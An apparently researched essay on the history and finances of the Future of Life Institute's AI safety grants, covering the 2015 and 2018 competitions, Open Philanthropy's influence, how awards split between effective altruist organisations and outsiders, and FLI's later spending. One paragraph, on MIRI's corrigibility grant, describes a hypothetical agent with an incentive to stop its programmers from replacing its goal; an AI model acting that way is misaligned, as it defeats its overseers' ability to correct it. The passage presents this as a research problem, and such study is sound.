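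Open Philanthropy took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's presence had been useful. That inference is weak, because Amodei also sat on the panel that approved those proposals. Four of his ten choices succeeded, compared with about half of the 75 or so proposals in the second round. The numbers are too small for the difference to mean much, but the panel seems to have felt free to turn his favourites down.

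### Musk's yearly limit and Open Philanthropy's money

Musk capped his contribution to the round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. Short projects were hard to fit into this schedule. A one-year project that cost $200,000 used a tenth of the first year's money and none of the money for the second and third years. If FLI spent part of the first year's money on short projects, it would have money left over in later years and no projects to spend it on.

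Lempel helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to fit the limit, mostly by spreading the work over more time. Open Philanthropy's own money came without the restriction, so it could also pay for projects that had to be short. Around May, Lempel's team told FLI to expect at least $1 million. The team settled on $1,186,000 after the final panel meeting, because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

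Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Some of them might have been funded anyway if FLI had cut the other grants. The eight may include some or all of the four winners that Amodei had supported in the first round. Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the money and, if these estimates are right, its involvement decided between eight and twelve of the awards, or between a fifth and a third of the total.

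Open Philanthropy had hoped for this kind of influence. According to the later review, a major reason for considering the grant was that FLI might involve Open Philanthropy more in the process if it was a potential funder. The prospect of money was enough to get it involved, since it didn't complete its grant until well after the competition was over. Lempel thought the influence had been worth the cost, though he was less sure it had been worth his own time.

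### The awards and their published totals

Full proposals were due on 17 May and could be up to 15 pages long, or 20 for centres. Outside experts reviewed them, and a panel met in late June to rank them and adjust their budgets. FLI reported 16 reviewers in its annual report. Tegmark describes the panel as AI professors and other researchers, but Open Philanthropy names only Amodei in its two accounts. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the meeting and concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on its contribution.

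FLI announced the 37 grants on 1 July 2015: 32 for projects, four for conferences and education, and one for a policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Fortune (2015) presented the programme as a joint effort by Musk, Open Philanthropy and FLI, so Open Philanthropy's role as the second funder was public. Published totals vary because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
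| $6,000,000 | Musk's contribution to the 2015 round |
| $1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy's contribution |
| $7,186,000 | The two together, which FLI gave as "about $7 million" or $7.1 million |
| $6,704,830 | The sum of the 37 amounts in FLI's published list |
| $4,000,000 | The part of Musk's pledge that FLI kept for later |
| $11,186,000 | Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant, which FLI rounded to $11 million |

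Another reported total, $6.5 million, is closest to the sum of the individual awards and may come from a different version of the list. FLI's annual report doesn't explain why those awards add up to about $400,000 less than the $7.1 million it reports. Running costs or later additions might account for the gap. The $4 million in reserve went towards a second round of grants, and the Future of Life Institute (2018) confirmed that both rounds came out of Musk's original $10 million. Adding the second round to the $11 million would therefore count the same money twice.

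The awards also reached researchers slowly. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, of which about $2.6 million (89%) went to the grants, mostly as first instalments. Musk allowed only $2 million a year, so the rest of the grant money presumably came from Open Philanthropy. Grantees with multi-year projects received a series of one-year grants, and some told Dewey's team that this made planning and hiring harder.

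### Complaints about the process

Applicants complained about several parts of the competition. Some couldn't tell which kinds of research were eligible. Open Philanthropy thought this confusion was understandable for such a new topic. Others didn't know whether to negotiate the 15% overhead cap with their universities. A few worried about who was on the review panel.

The most serious complaint was about budget size. After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists to say that small budgets would improve their chances. It expected $250,000 projects to win funding much more often than $500,000 ones, and $100,000 projects to do better still. FLI argued that because of its low overhead, a grant would fund more research than a federal grant of the same size, and that a small award now might lead to a larger one later. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing.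 The applicants it spoke to stayed in, but researchers at leading institutions withdrew some strong proposals between the rounds.

The finalists evidently took the advice. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000, the bottom of the range in the call. The median was about $130,000, and the largest, to Russell, was $342,727. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student.

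Small budgets may have affected which subjects got funded. Open Philanthropy noticed that few of the winning projects involved deep learning, the training of large neural networks, even though it was at the forefront of AI research. It suspected that pressure on budgets was part of the reason. That seems plausible, since the research on NIH grants suggests that money has to be generous to draw established scientists away from their existing work. If so, $60,000 a year was unlikely to attract a busy laboratory, though it was worth much more to an independent researcher who wanted to work on AI safety anyway. Open Philanthropy also became more worried that some academics had used the language of safety to describe work they would have done anyway.

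Open Philanthropy also had complaints. Lempel's team felt that FLI sometimes understated problems because it wanted Open Philanthropy's money as well as its advice. Before choosing how many applicants to invite to the second round, FLI polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. They also thought that parts of the process might have gone more smoothly with more planning, a less compressed schedule and more advice from outside experts on AI grant competitions. They blamed themselves for a misunderstanding over the press release.

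These criticisms come from people on good terms with FLI, and an outsider might have been harsher. FLI's staff reviewed both of Open Philanthropy's accounts before publication, and the second relies on the impressions of Lempel and Dewey, who had helped run the process they were assessing. By then Dewey had become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.

### Did the panel favour insiders?

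Open Philanthropy's later review allows a rough check on its view that the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already in AI safety. It counted eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruist community, and two more to the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley group that teaches reasoning skills, and its summer programme. That makes at least ten of the 37 grants. For insiders to have had the same success rate as outsiders, they would have had to submit about 80 of the 300 applications. That many is hard to believe, because the field had consisted almost entirely of FHI and MIRI a year earlier.

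So insiders probably did win more often than outsiders, but that doesn't prove favouritism. They had spent years on the questions the call prioritised, and many of them could work for little money. A panel of strangers might have made many of the same choices under the same rules. If so, most of the insiders' advantage came from the priorities that Dewey, Russell and the others had written before the competition opened, and replacing Amodei on the panel would have changed only a few grants.

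## What the 37 grants of 2015 paid for

Seven of FLI's 37 grants, worth 35% of the money, went to organisations in the effective altruist network. Most of that money was a single $1.5 million grant for a policy centre under Nick Bostrom. The other recipients were mostly university researchers with no known tie to the network, and their subjects ranged from software verification to liability law.

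### How the money divides

The tables below combine the list of awards in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) with the project summaries in the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Each grant counts once, under the main question in its title and summary. An "N" marks a grant held at FHI, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) or SPARC, CFAR's summer school for gifted teenagers. A question mark means the recipient worked elsewhere but had some connection with these groups or their subject.

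| Topic | Recipients | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable software and machine learning | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Platzer, Rubinstein, Veloso, Ziebart | 10 | $1,660,144 | 24.8% |
| Aligning and controlling advanced AI | Christiano (?), Evans (N), Fallenstein (N), Herd, Kumar (?), Russell, Sotala (?), Steunebrink, Weller | 9 | $1,271,739 | 19.0% |
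| Law, weapons and the economy | Asaro, Parkes, Roff, Vardi, Webb, Wellman | 6 | $799,210 | 11.9% |
| Forecasting and strategy | Baum (?), Bostrom (N), Cotton-Barratt (N), Grace (N), Selman | 5 | $1,793,930 | 26.8% |
| Ethics of machines and of AI research | Conitzer, Rossi, Weld, Wooldridge | 4 | $800,000 | 11.9% |
| Training and workshops | Salamon (N), Steinhardt (N), Wallach | 3 | $379,807 | 5.7% |
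| Total | | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

| Recipient's tie to the network | Grants | Share of grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network organisation (N) | 7 | 18.9% | $2,345,999 | 35.0% |
| Doubtful (?) | 4 | 10.8% | $206,750 | 3.1% |
| No known tie | 26 | 70.3% | $4,152,081 | 61.9% |

Some recipients who appear to be outside the network may have had ties to it. Ramana Kumar was at Cambridge, but MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015) announced that he would do the work with its researcher Benja Fallenstein. Paul Christiano held his grant at Berkeley, but he was a central figure in the network's debates about alignment. Sotala, who won $20,000, is a LessWrong member. Seth Baum ran a separate institute that studied the same kinds of catastrophe as FHI. The $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre may not all have stayed inside the network, because FHI shared the centre with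 CSER and some of the money presumably went to Cambridge.

Some of the topic labels are debatable too. David Parkes of Harvard wanted to use economic theory to design rules that would get many AI systems with different owners to behave well together, which could count as alignment. Long Ouyang's project, on software that works out which program a user wants from a few examples, could also count as alignment. Adrian Weller's plan for AI agents that police other agents might belong under ethics. None of the three had a known tie, so moving them would not change the second table.

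The network's share of the money was larger than its share of the grants because of one award, to Bostrom's centre, which received 22.4% of the total (or 20.9% of the $7,186,000 that the two donors gave). That award, MIRI's two grants, and the grants to CFAR, SPARC and Owen Cotton-Barratt's project at the Centre for Effective Altruism were together worth $2,118,787. These six were 16% of the grants and 32% of the money. The seventh grant went to Owain Evans, whom FLI listed under the University of Oxford, but both MIRI and the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) place his project at FHI. Excluding the centre's grant, network organisations won 16.7% of the remaining 36 grants and 16.3% of the remaining money, so their other awards were on average about as large as everyone else's.

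Before it saw any applications, FLI had decided to fund a policy centre and to give a centre far more than a project. In 2015 FHI was an obvious candidate to run one. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI. If FLI had divided the same money among ten policy projects, the network's share would probably have been much lower, even with the same reviewers.

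FHI and MIRI, which had done almost all the field's work a year earlier, together won four of the 37 grants and 30% of the money, including CSER's share.

### Where the network's grants were concentrated

Network organisations won none of the 20 grants on reliability, on ethics, or on law, weapons and the economy. Those grants accounted for 49% of the money. Network organisations won three of the five grants on forecasting and strategy, and 93% of the money for those topics. In alignment, they won two of the nine grants and 38% of the money, or five grants and 46% if the doubtful cases count.

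The network explanation therefore fits the strategy grants well. Musk's donation paid mostly network members to think about where AI was going and what governments should do about it. Cotton-Barratt's project set out to model how long advanced AI might take to arrive and how quickly extra work would bring diminishing returns, and then to recommend what the AI safety community should fund. Bostrom's centre ran a workshop session with Open Philanthropy on ideas for major funders. In both cases, money from outside the network helped its members advise on how to spend later funding.

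The training grants also supported the network's own recruitment. CFAR planned a workshop to teach 45 promising AI students the thinking skills it considered most relevant to alignment, and meant to keep in touch with them afterwards. SPARC offered its teenagers classes on AI and on choosing a career with a large positive impact, with AI safety research as a leading option. These two grants came to $199,807, or 3% of the total, but they reached people at the career stage when they are easiest to influence.

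The reliability grants are harder to interpret. None of their recipients had a known tie to the network, but this shows only that the applicants came from outside it. At least five of the ten grants, worth $911,049, were on topics that Open Philanthropy favoured, such as transparency and robustness, and its adviser Dario Amodei had a vote on the panel.

The split between subjects stayed close to what the call had announced. Computer science received about 54% of the money, compared with an expected 50%, if we count three projects on building ethics into software. Forecasting and strategy received 27%, compared with 20%; law, ethics and economics 14%, compared with 15%; and training 6%, compared with 15%. Perhaps there weren't many good proposals for training. Apart from training, the people who wrote the call seem to have shaped the split more than the panel did.

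### From liability law to theories of agents

Peter Asaro of the New School in New York received $116,974 to study who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. A self-driving car or a shopping program may do something its makers could not have predicted, and nobody can sue the system itself, because it isn't a legal person. Asaro planned to separate the senses in which such a system might be an agent: whether it caused the harm, whether the law could treat it as responsible, and whether it could deserve blame. He would then review existing liability law and write a book with recommendations for regulators.

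Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 for work on keeping AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". The phrase is hard to apply, because a soldier who has two seconds to approve each target a machine proposes is formally in control, but few people would call that control meaningful. Roff's project and Asaro's both addressed example questions from the call for proposals, and neither project depends on machines becoming smarter than people.

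Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, received $200,000 for work on systems that can cope with situations their designers didn't anticipate. He described the history of AI as a move from "known knowns", such as chess, to "known unknowns", where a program assigns probabilities to possibilities its designers specified. Neither approach prepares a program for possibilities its designers left out. For example, a classifier trained on cars, cyclists and pedestrians will usually label a loose horse as one of the three.

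Dietterich's team proposed to combine such classifiers with anomaly detection, which measures how much a new case differs from the training examples. They started from conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate, provided that new cases resemble old ones. Scores from an anomaly detector would help show when they did not. For systems that act as well as classify, the team wanted agents that first rule out unsafe actions and then choose the most useful one that remains. Such an agent would also monitor more of its surroundings than its task required, to notice side effects, and would ask people for help in situations it could not handle.

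Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University also received $200,000, to make robots explain their behavior. She worked with mobile service robots called CoBots, which record what their sensors detect and what they do. Her team planned to extract explanations from those records, so that someone could ask a robot why it had done or recommended something and correct it if the answer was wrong. Two papers in 2016 described how a robot could narrate its experience.

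The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, who wanted machines to learn what people value. An ordinary AI system receives an objective and gets better at achieving it. If the objective is wrong, making the system more capable can make the results worse. An existing technique, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from someone's behaviour to the objective that would explain it. Russell proposed turning this into a cooperative game between a person and a machine. In the version his group published in 2016, both players are rewarded according to the person's objective, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine does better if it learns the objective from the person's behaviour.

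A simple learner would misread people, because people often fail at things they care about. In his summary, Russell points out that the lack of a cure for cancer doesn't mean humanity doesn't want one. Evans's project at FHI, which received $227,212, addressed the same problem by studying how to infer preferences from people who procrastinate, act on impulse or plan badly. Russell, an outsider, and Evans, a network member, were working on the same question with similar methods. Open Philanthropy singled out both projects as early attempts at value learning that might be useful.

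Fallenstein's $250,000 grant funded MIRI's mathematical approach to alignment. One part concerned corrigibility. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if its programmers leave it alone, and 10 if they replace the goal with a better one. Stopping the programmers then serves its present goal better. MIRI planned to build simplified models of agents without that incentive. In its summary, MIRI compares them to the simple model of a multistage rocket that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wrote down in 1903, long before anyone could build one. Another part concerned the fact that agents are part of the world they reason about, which most theories in AI ignore for convenience.

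Kumar's smaller grant of $36,750 supported the same programme. Ideally, an agent that rewrites itself would first prove that its successor will be safe. But Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently strong system of proof cannot prove its own consistency. An agent therefore has trouble accepting an action as safe just because a successor using the same system has proved it safe. Kumar planned to implement some proposed workarounds in a theorem prover.

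FLI also gave $196,650 to Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who thought this approach was mistaken. He argued in his summary that proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions and end up "not proving much at all". He wanted instead to let a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep the ones that worked in practice, while people tested whether it stayed within its limits as it grew. The panel thus gave similar sums to MIRI's approach and to a rival that rejected its premises, which a programme that simply followed MIRI's agenda would probably not have done.

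None of the 37 projects studied containment (keeping a dangerous system in an environment it cannot escape), although at least one unsuccessful applicant had proposed doing so.

### Open Philanthropy's verdicts

In its later review of the programme, Open Philanthropy sorted most of the grants into groups. It named almost none of the projects, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation.

| Grants | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
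|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6, on policy and strategy | It would probably not have funded them, and some might have happened anyway |
| 8, to people or organisations in effective altruism | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway |
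| 2, to CFAR and SPARC | Likely to be valuable |
| 8 | No verdict on the group |

The last row assumes that the groups do not overlap. Daniel Dewey and his colleagues made the judgements but had little confidence in several, because they had not evaluated the projects in depth.

The six policy and strategy projects are the most direct evidence that Musk's money paid for work the network's main funder would not have funded. They probably include some of the work on law, weapons and the economy, but the review gives no amounts. If they were roughly the six grants in that row of the first table, they received about 12% of the money. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had praised the breadth of the awards and mentioned the economic and weapons projects as examples. Presumably it was glad that somebody was funding them but did not want to fund more.

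Open Philanthropy's ten grants to effective altruists, CFAR and SPARC nearly match the eleven marked as network or doubtful in the table. The two counts would match if Open Philanthropy left out one of the doubtful cases. They would also match if it classed Bostrom's centre as policy and strategy, but that seems less likely, given how much money it later gave FHI.

Its verdict on the eight effective altruist grants is more damaging than it first appears, because if the recipients would have done similar work anyway, FLI's money partly replaced other money they could have raised. MIRI is a plausible example. It said its $250,000 would pay for workshops and a few person-years of work on problems in its existing technical agenda, and it had decided in January, before the competition opened, to prepare for growth. The grant was spread over three years, and each year's share equaled about 7% of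 MIRI's 2014 revenue.

AI Impacts, the forecasting project that MIRI hosted, received $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the money would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. A project that small could easily have stopped without the FLI grant.

Open Philanthropy also reviewed first-year reports from the eight projects that had been below the funding cutoff until it contributed. It judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than it expected. That is a good record for the weakest of the winners, although the grantees wrote the reports themselves.

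The best-known measures of the programme's output are less reliable. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, and Open Philanthropy repeated both figures as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across safety ideas. FLI's page on the programme lists exactly 43 publications, presumably the ones counted, but they include a working paper and two technical reports, one of them from 2013, two years before the grants. The 87 workshops include those that grantees only attended.

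At least ten of the 43 publications (23%) have a first author at FHI or MIRI. That proportion is a little above the network's share of the grants and well below its share of the money. It is weak evidence of which recipients were more productive, because Bostrom's centre had hardly begun to spend its money.

### New research or new labels

Open Philanthropy gave no examples or numbers to support its worry that some researchers had relabelled work they would have done anyway.

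The summaries show applicants fitting their subjects to the call. Asaro, for example, repeated the call's phrase "supersede current capabilities" in his abstract. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford proposed a code of ethics for AI research, based on cases in medicine, driverless vehicles and automated trading, and added that the project would consider future research into superintelligence. Applicants normally tailor their proposals to a call, so the wording is weak evidence of whether the research changed.

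Stefano Ermon's $250,000 project at Stanford shows how hard that is to judge. A self-driving car usually estimates the chance that a pedestrian will cross the road using approximate calculations with no guarantee of accuracy. Ermon proposed faster methods that would guarantee it. His group's first papers were about counting, sampling and approximation, the mathematical problems underlying those calculations. Progress on these problems could make autonomous systems safer, and the call for proposals had explicitly invited work on verification. But a specialist in probabilistic reasoning might well have worked on them without FLI. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy had Ermon in mind.

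In the announcement of the grants, Dietterich told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that his would launch work on "unknown unknowns", and Francesca Rossi, who received $275,000 to study ethical constraints on systems that make group decisions, said that the programme filled a gap in international funding. Recipients tend to say such things in press releases, so a better test of whether the grants changed their research would compare each grantee's papers before and after 2015 with the text of the call, as Myers did for medical researchers. His results suggest that established professors would have changed their research only a little, especially for the sums FLI was offering.

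Open Philanthropy thought that the effective altruists, too, would have done similar work without the grants, although their work was already labelled as safety research. If that is right, and academics did relabel existing work, much of the programme's money went to people who continued what they were doing, both inside and outside the network. The nine projects that Open Philanthropy liked and thought unlikely to have happened otherwise are the best candidates for research that FLI added.

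Relabelled work also weakens the case that an outside donor produced a different agenda. If a verification researcher would have written the same papers on a federal grant, the variety in FLI's list partly reflects variety that already existed in computer science. FLI's choice to fund that variety as safety research still matters, because it gave funders and researchers a wider idea of what safety research could include.

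### Which grants counted as safety

The spreadsheet behind Sebastian Farquhar's 2017 article, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, shows which grants one person close to the network counted as AI safety. It includes 34 of the 37. It omits Asaro's grant on liability, Roff's on weapons, and a $69,000 grant to Moshe Vardi of Rice University for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. These three grants totaled $322,892, or 4.8% of the money awarded.

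The omissions fit Farquhar's decision to leave out near-term policy, but he didn't apply it strictly. Under strategy, he included Michael Webb's study of taxes and subsidies during the transition to a fully automated economy, and Michael Wellman's project at the University of Michigan on how trading algorithms could destabilise financial markets, which they already dominated in 2015. Farquhar may have just overlooked Vardi's summit, since he warned that he might have missed organisations that belonged in the count.

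The three grants would add only about $120,000 to his figure of $6.56 million for 2016, at the rate of spending he assumed for FLI's grantees. Their omission matters because all three went to people with no known tie to the network, and because FLI had explicitly invited work on weapons, liability and jobs. Someone who relied on the spreadsheet would not learn that Musk's money had supported work on autonomous weapons.

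Farquhar still counted a wide range of projects as AI safety, including work on trading algorithms, a code of ethics for researchers, proofs about ordinary software and a robot that describes its day. His count depended on who regarded a project as AI safety, and many professors probably qualified mainly because they had an FLI grant. Without its grant, Wellman's study would have been considered research on finance. The network thus came to see most of what an outside donor had funded as part of its own field, except for the three grants furthest from its usual concerns.

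His categories also provide a check on the first table. He classed 21 grants as technical safety research: the 19 in the table's rows on reliability and alignment, plus two of the machine ethics projects. He put Parkes, Webb and Wellman under strategy, which lowers the network's share of the strategy money from 93% to 74%.

### What the grantees did next

Insiders and outsiders did not stay separate for long. In 2016 MIRI and FHI held a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, with more than 50 participants from 25 institutions. Russell, Dietterich, Rossi, Wellman, Steunebrink and Bart Selman of Cornell all took part, and none of them had a known tie to the network when they won their grants. Dietterich gave the overview talk at the workshop on transparency. He also organised a workshop on reliable machine learning at a major conference that June, with Percy Liang of Stanford, Weller,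 Jacob Steinhardt and two MIRI researchers. Open Philanthropy thought the June workshop had been good for the field.

These contacts make later evidence harder to interpret. By the end of 2016, a funder who asked Dietterich or Russell for advice would have been talking to someone who knew MIRI's researchers, even if the funder had never heard of effective altruism.

Russell taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" with two Berkeley colleagues in the spring of 2016, and a research centre of the same name opened there that August. He and Bostrom also became the leaders of the Berkeley and Oxford branches of the new Leverhulme centre, according to the Future of Life Institute. Rossi had moved from the University of Padova to IBM's research division by the time of the Berkeley workshops.

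The recipients inside the network increasingly relied on the network's own money. CFAR and SPARC received separate grants from Open Philanthropy, and Steinhardt, who had held the SPARC grant, became one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. It later recommended awards to FHI of up to £13.4 million over three years, more than ten times what Musk's programme had provided for Bostrom's centre. Some of the largest parts were for hiring in biosecurity and AI governance, and for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt.

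## The Future of Life Institute's grants after 2015

Open Philanthropy lists five more grants to FLI after the first competition, made between 2016 and 2020 and worth $726,000 in total, and none since. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI coins worth about $665 million, and FLI no longer needed money from Open Philanthropy or Musk. FLI now spends heavily on campaigns against the companies building advanced AI, something Open Philanthropy has mostly not done.

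### The second competition

FLI opened its second round in December 2017. The call for proposals, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), was limited to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Applicants had to address AGI directly or explain why their project was a necessary step towards making it safe. FLI's reason was that many new groups and funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but most worked on problems with existing machine learning systems or their near successors.

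The narrower call was closer to the network's interests. A study of liability or autonomous weapons, which could get funding in 2015, now needed a link to AGI. FLI also listed topics it wanted studied, based on suggestions from "a number of technical AI safety researchers" it didn't name. The field was still small, so some of them probably belonged to the network.

Musk's money paid for the research. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 in 2017, mainly to organise and run the competition. Nick Beckstead, the former FHI researcher who had also worked on the 2015 grant, investigated the 2017 grant before it was made. FLI kept its outside reviewers' names confidential, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers helped choose the winners again.

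According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied for a total of $47 million. FLI funded ten of them, or one in 18, compared with about one in eight in 2015. The median award rose from about $130,000 to $222,000, so FLI may have learned from the complaints about small budgets, although it still asked applicants to budget tightly.

The amounts below come from Conn (2018), *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. As in the 2015 tables, "N" marks a network organisation and a question mark marks a doubtful case.

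| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe (N) | Governing advanced AI, including China's policies and ways to verify agreements | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter | A mathematical theory of how to control a generally intelligent agent | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Learning the differing preferences of people who work with robots | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans (N) | Whether hard reasoning can be split into small tasks | $225,000 |
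| The Anh Han | Incentives for safe behaviour in a race to build AI | $224,747 |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Measuring how general a system is, and the risks that follow | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone | Teaching morality to teams of robots through human feedback | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum | Modelling how people cooperate | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon | Learning goals from several people or machines that interact | $100,000 |
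| James Miller (?) | A guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

Dafoe had a post at Yale, but his Governance of AI Program was part of FHI. He and Evans won 20% of the grants and 25% of the money. In 2015 network organisations had won 19% of the grants and 35% of the money, mostly for Bostrom's centre. Network members didn't win a larger share in a call devoted to the network's main subject, but with only ten grants, one different decision would have changed their share of the grants by ten percentage points.

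FLI had expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and related technical work. The technical share was 71% if only the Dafoe, Han and Miller projects count as non-technical, so the split again followed the call closely.

Two projects show how close the new agenda was to debates inside the network, regardless of who did the research. Evans wanted to test an assumption behind a proposal by Paul Christiano, which the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes. In the proposal, a person who can't judge the answer to a hard question splits it into easier questions, gives them to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the replies. Researchers then train a new assistant to imitate this slow combined system, and the person repeats the process with the better assistant. In principle, the person and her assistants always know more together than the system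 they oversee. This works only if hard problems can be broken into small, mostly independent pieces, and Evans planned to test this by having people play the part of the AI.

Hutter, at the Australian National University, started from his own mathematical theory of a perfectly general agent. Such an agent doesn't model itself reliably or explore safely, because the theory treats it as separate from the world it acts on. MIRI had received funding in 2015 to work on the same problem.

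Ermon's second grant is relevant to Open Philanthropy's worry that academics were relabelling their existing work. His first project was about fast approximate calculation, while his second was explicitly about aligning machines with human values. The first grant may have drawn him towards the subject, or he may have learned how to describe his work in terms that appealed to FLI. FLI told applicants that it would not fund existing research programmes recast to fit the call, and would not renew any such grant it made by mistake.

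### The end of Musk's money

The two rounds, $6 million in 2015 and $2 million in 2018, account for $8 million of Musk's $10 million. It is unclear whether the other $2 million went to research or running costs, or whether Musk paid it at all. FLI spent about $3 million in 2018, including some continuing payments to first-round grantees, and thanked Musk for making the grants programme possible, but its totals combine his money with gifts from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and others.

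By 2020 FLI was a small charity again, with an income of $482,479 that year according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of its tax filings. FLI's money had come from outside the effective altruist network in 2015. If Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant of $176,000 all arrived that year, the network's largest funder provided more than a third of FLI's 2020 income.

### Buterin's gift

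In 2021, Buterin received a huge, unsolicited quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, which he turned into roughly $1 billion of philanthropy (Malwa, 2026). FLI received its share in May 2021 (Bordelon, 2024). It valued the coins at €603 million in a European Union filing, and its spokesman, Ben Cumming, later gave their final value as $665.8 million.

FLI ended up with much less than that to spend. Its accounts show a loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets in 2021, which would leave about $542 million of the gift, and a further loss of $150.8 million on investments in 2022. Together, these losses come to about 41% of the coins' original value. The accounts do not separate the coins from whatever FLI bought after selling them, so $542 million is an estimate of what FLI received for the coins.

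In 2022, FLI moved most of the money elsewhere, giving $372.7 million to other charities and ending the year with net assets of $11.6 million. Cumming told Bordelon that the "vast majority" had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets. Most of the total was presumably an endowment transfer, so that year's grants show very little about FLI's agenda.

One of the related charities, the Lightcone Foundation in Nevada, now supplies nearly all of FLI's income. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation* reports that the foundation held $147.7 million in 2022. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists a grant of $21.05 million to FLI, the same amount FLI recorded as donated investments in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* reports only $85,000 from individual and new donors that year. The Future of Life Institute's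 *Financial Statements* for 2025 lists a contribution of $45.2 million from Lightcone, more than 99% of FLI's income.

So FLI doesn't have to persuade anyone outside its own group of charities to pay for its work. That includes Buterin, who gave the money unconditionally and has no role in FLI's decisions, whereas an annual donor could have threatened to stop giving. In 2026 he told the story of the gift, partly to complain about how FLI was using it. According to Malwa, Buterin had backed a broad plan for reducing existential risks and now thought FLI had turned to aggressive political and cultural campaigning, which he feared could prove authoritarian, fragile and counterproductive. He also praised some of its recent work.

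Buterin was familiar with the network's ideas and gave money to MIRI in the same year. FLI became financially independent of the network, but its board changed little. Tallinn, who has backed organisations throughout the field, is still one of its five directors.

### Fellowships, small grants and campaigns

FLI first used the money much as Open Philanthropy might have. In July 2021 it announced a $25 million grants programme, which later included the Vitalik Buterin fellowships for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on "AI existential safety". These fellowships reach people early in their careers, as the network's own training programmes do.

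The Future of Life Institute's later grants are easier to distinguish from Open Philanthropy's. In 2024 it awarded $15,000 each to 16 of 130 entrants from 39 countries (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Ten awards went to studies of how AI might affect the United Nations' goals on poverty, health, energy and climate, with topics including maternal mortality in South Africa and Kenya, health care in Ethiopia and heat in India. The other six went to designs for global institutions, such as a treaty banning misaligned AGI and a "Fair Trade" label for AI. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the programme, argued that companies were spending unprecedented sums on more powerful systems when narrower ones could already help with specific problems.

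The 16 awards covered a wide geographical range but totaled only $240,000, about 3% of what FLI gave away that year. Counting grants rather than dollars would therefore overstate how much of FLI's agenda was development.

FLI has also paid for a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University, according to GRAIL's *Future of Life Institute*. FLI's *2025 Grants* lists support for "Unmasking AI", which investigates the relationship between large technology companies and governments and aims to influence regulation. FLI's *Foresight Institute* (2026) lists a $485,000 grant to that institute for a programme that develops hopeful visions of the future.

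The Future of Life Institute's accounts give a better idea of the balance. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from its *Audited Financial Statements*.

| Spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | $9.2 million | $7.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Marketing and communications | $1.0 million | $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Everything else | $6.2 million | $8.3 million | $13.7 million |
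| Total | $16.3 million | $17.4 million | $46.2 million |

Spending on marketing and communications grew about sixfold in two years. Grants more than tripled in 2025, but they can also pay for advocacy, as "Unmasking AI" shows, so the first row doesn't measure research spending.

FLI's main projects in 2026 have been political, including an index that grades AI companies on safety and a campaign called "Protect What's Human". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI organised, has endorsements from groups outside AI safety research, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Buterin praised the declaration, among other projects. After November's midterm elections, FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman (2026), announced in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning".

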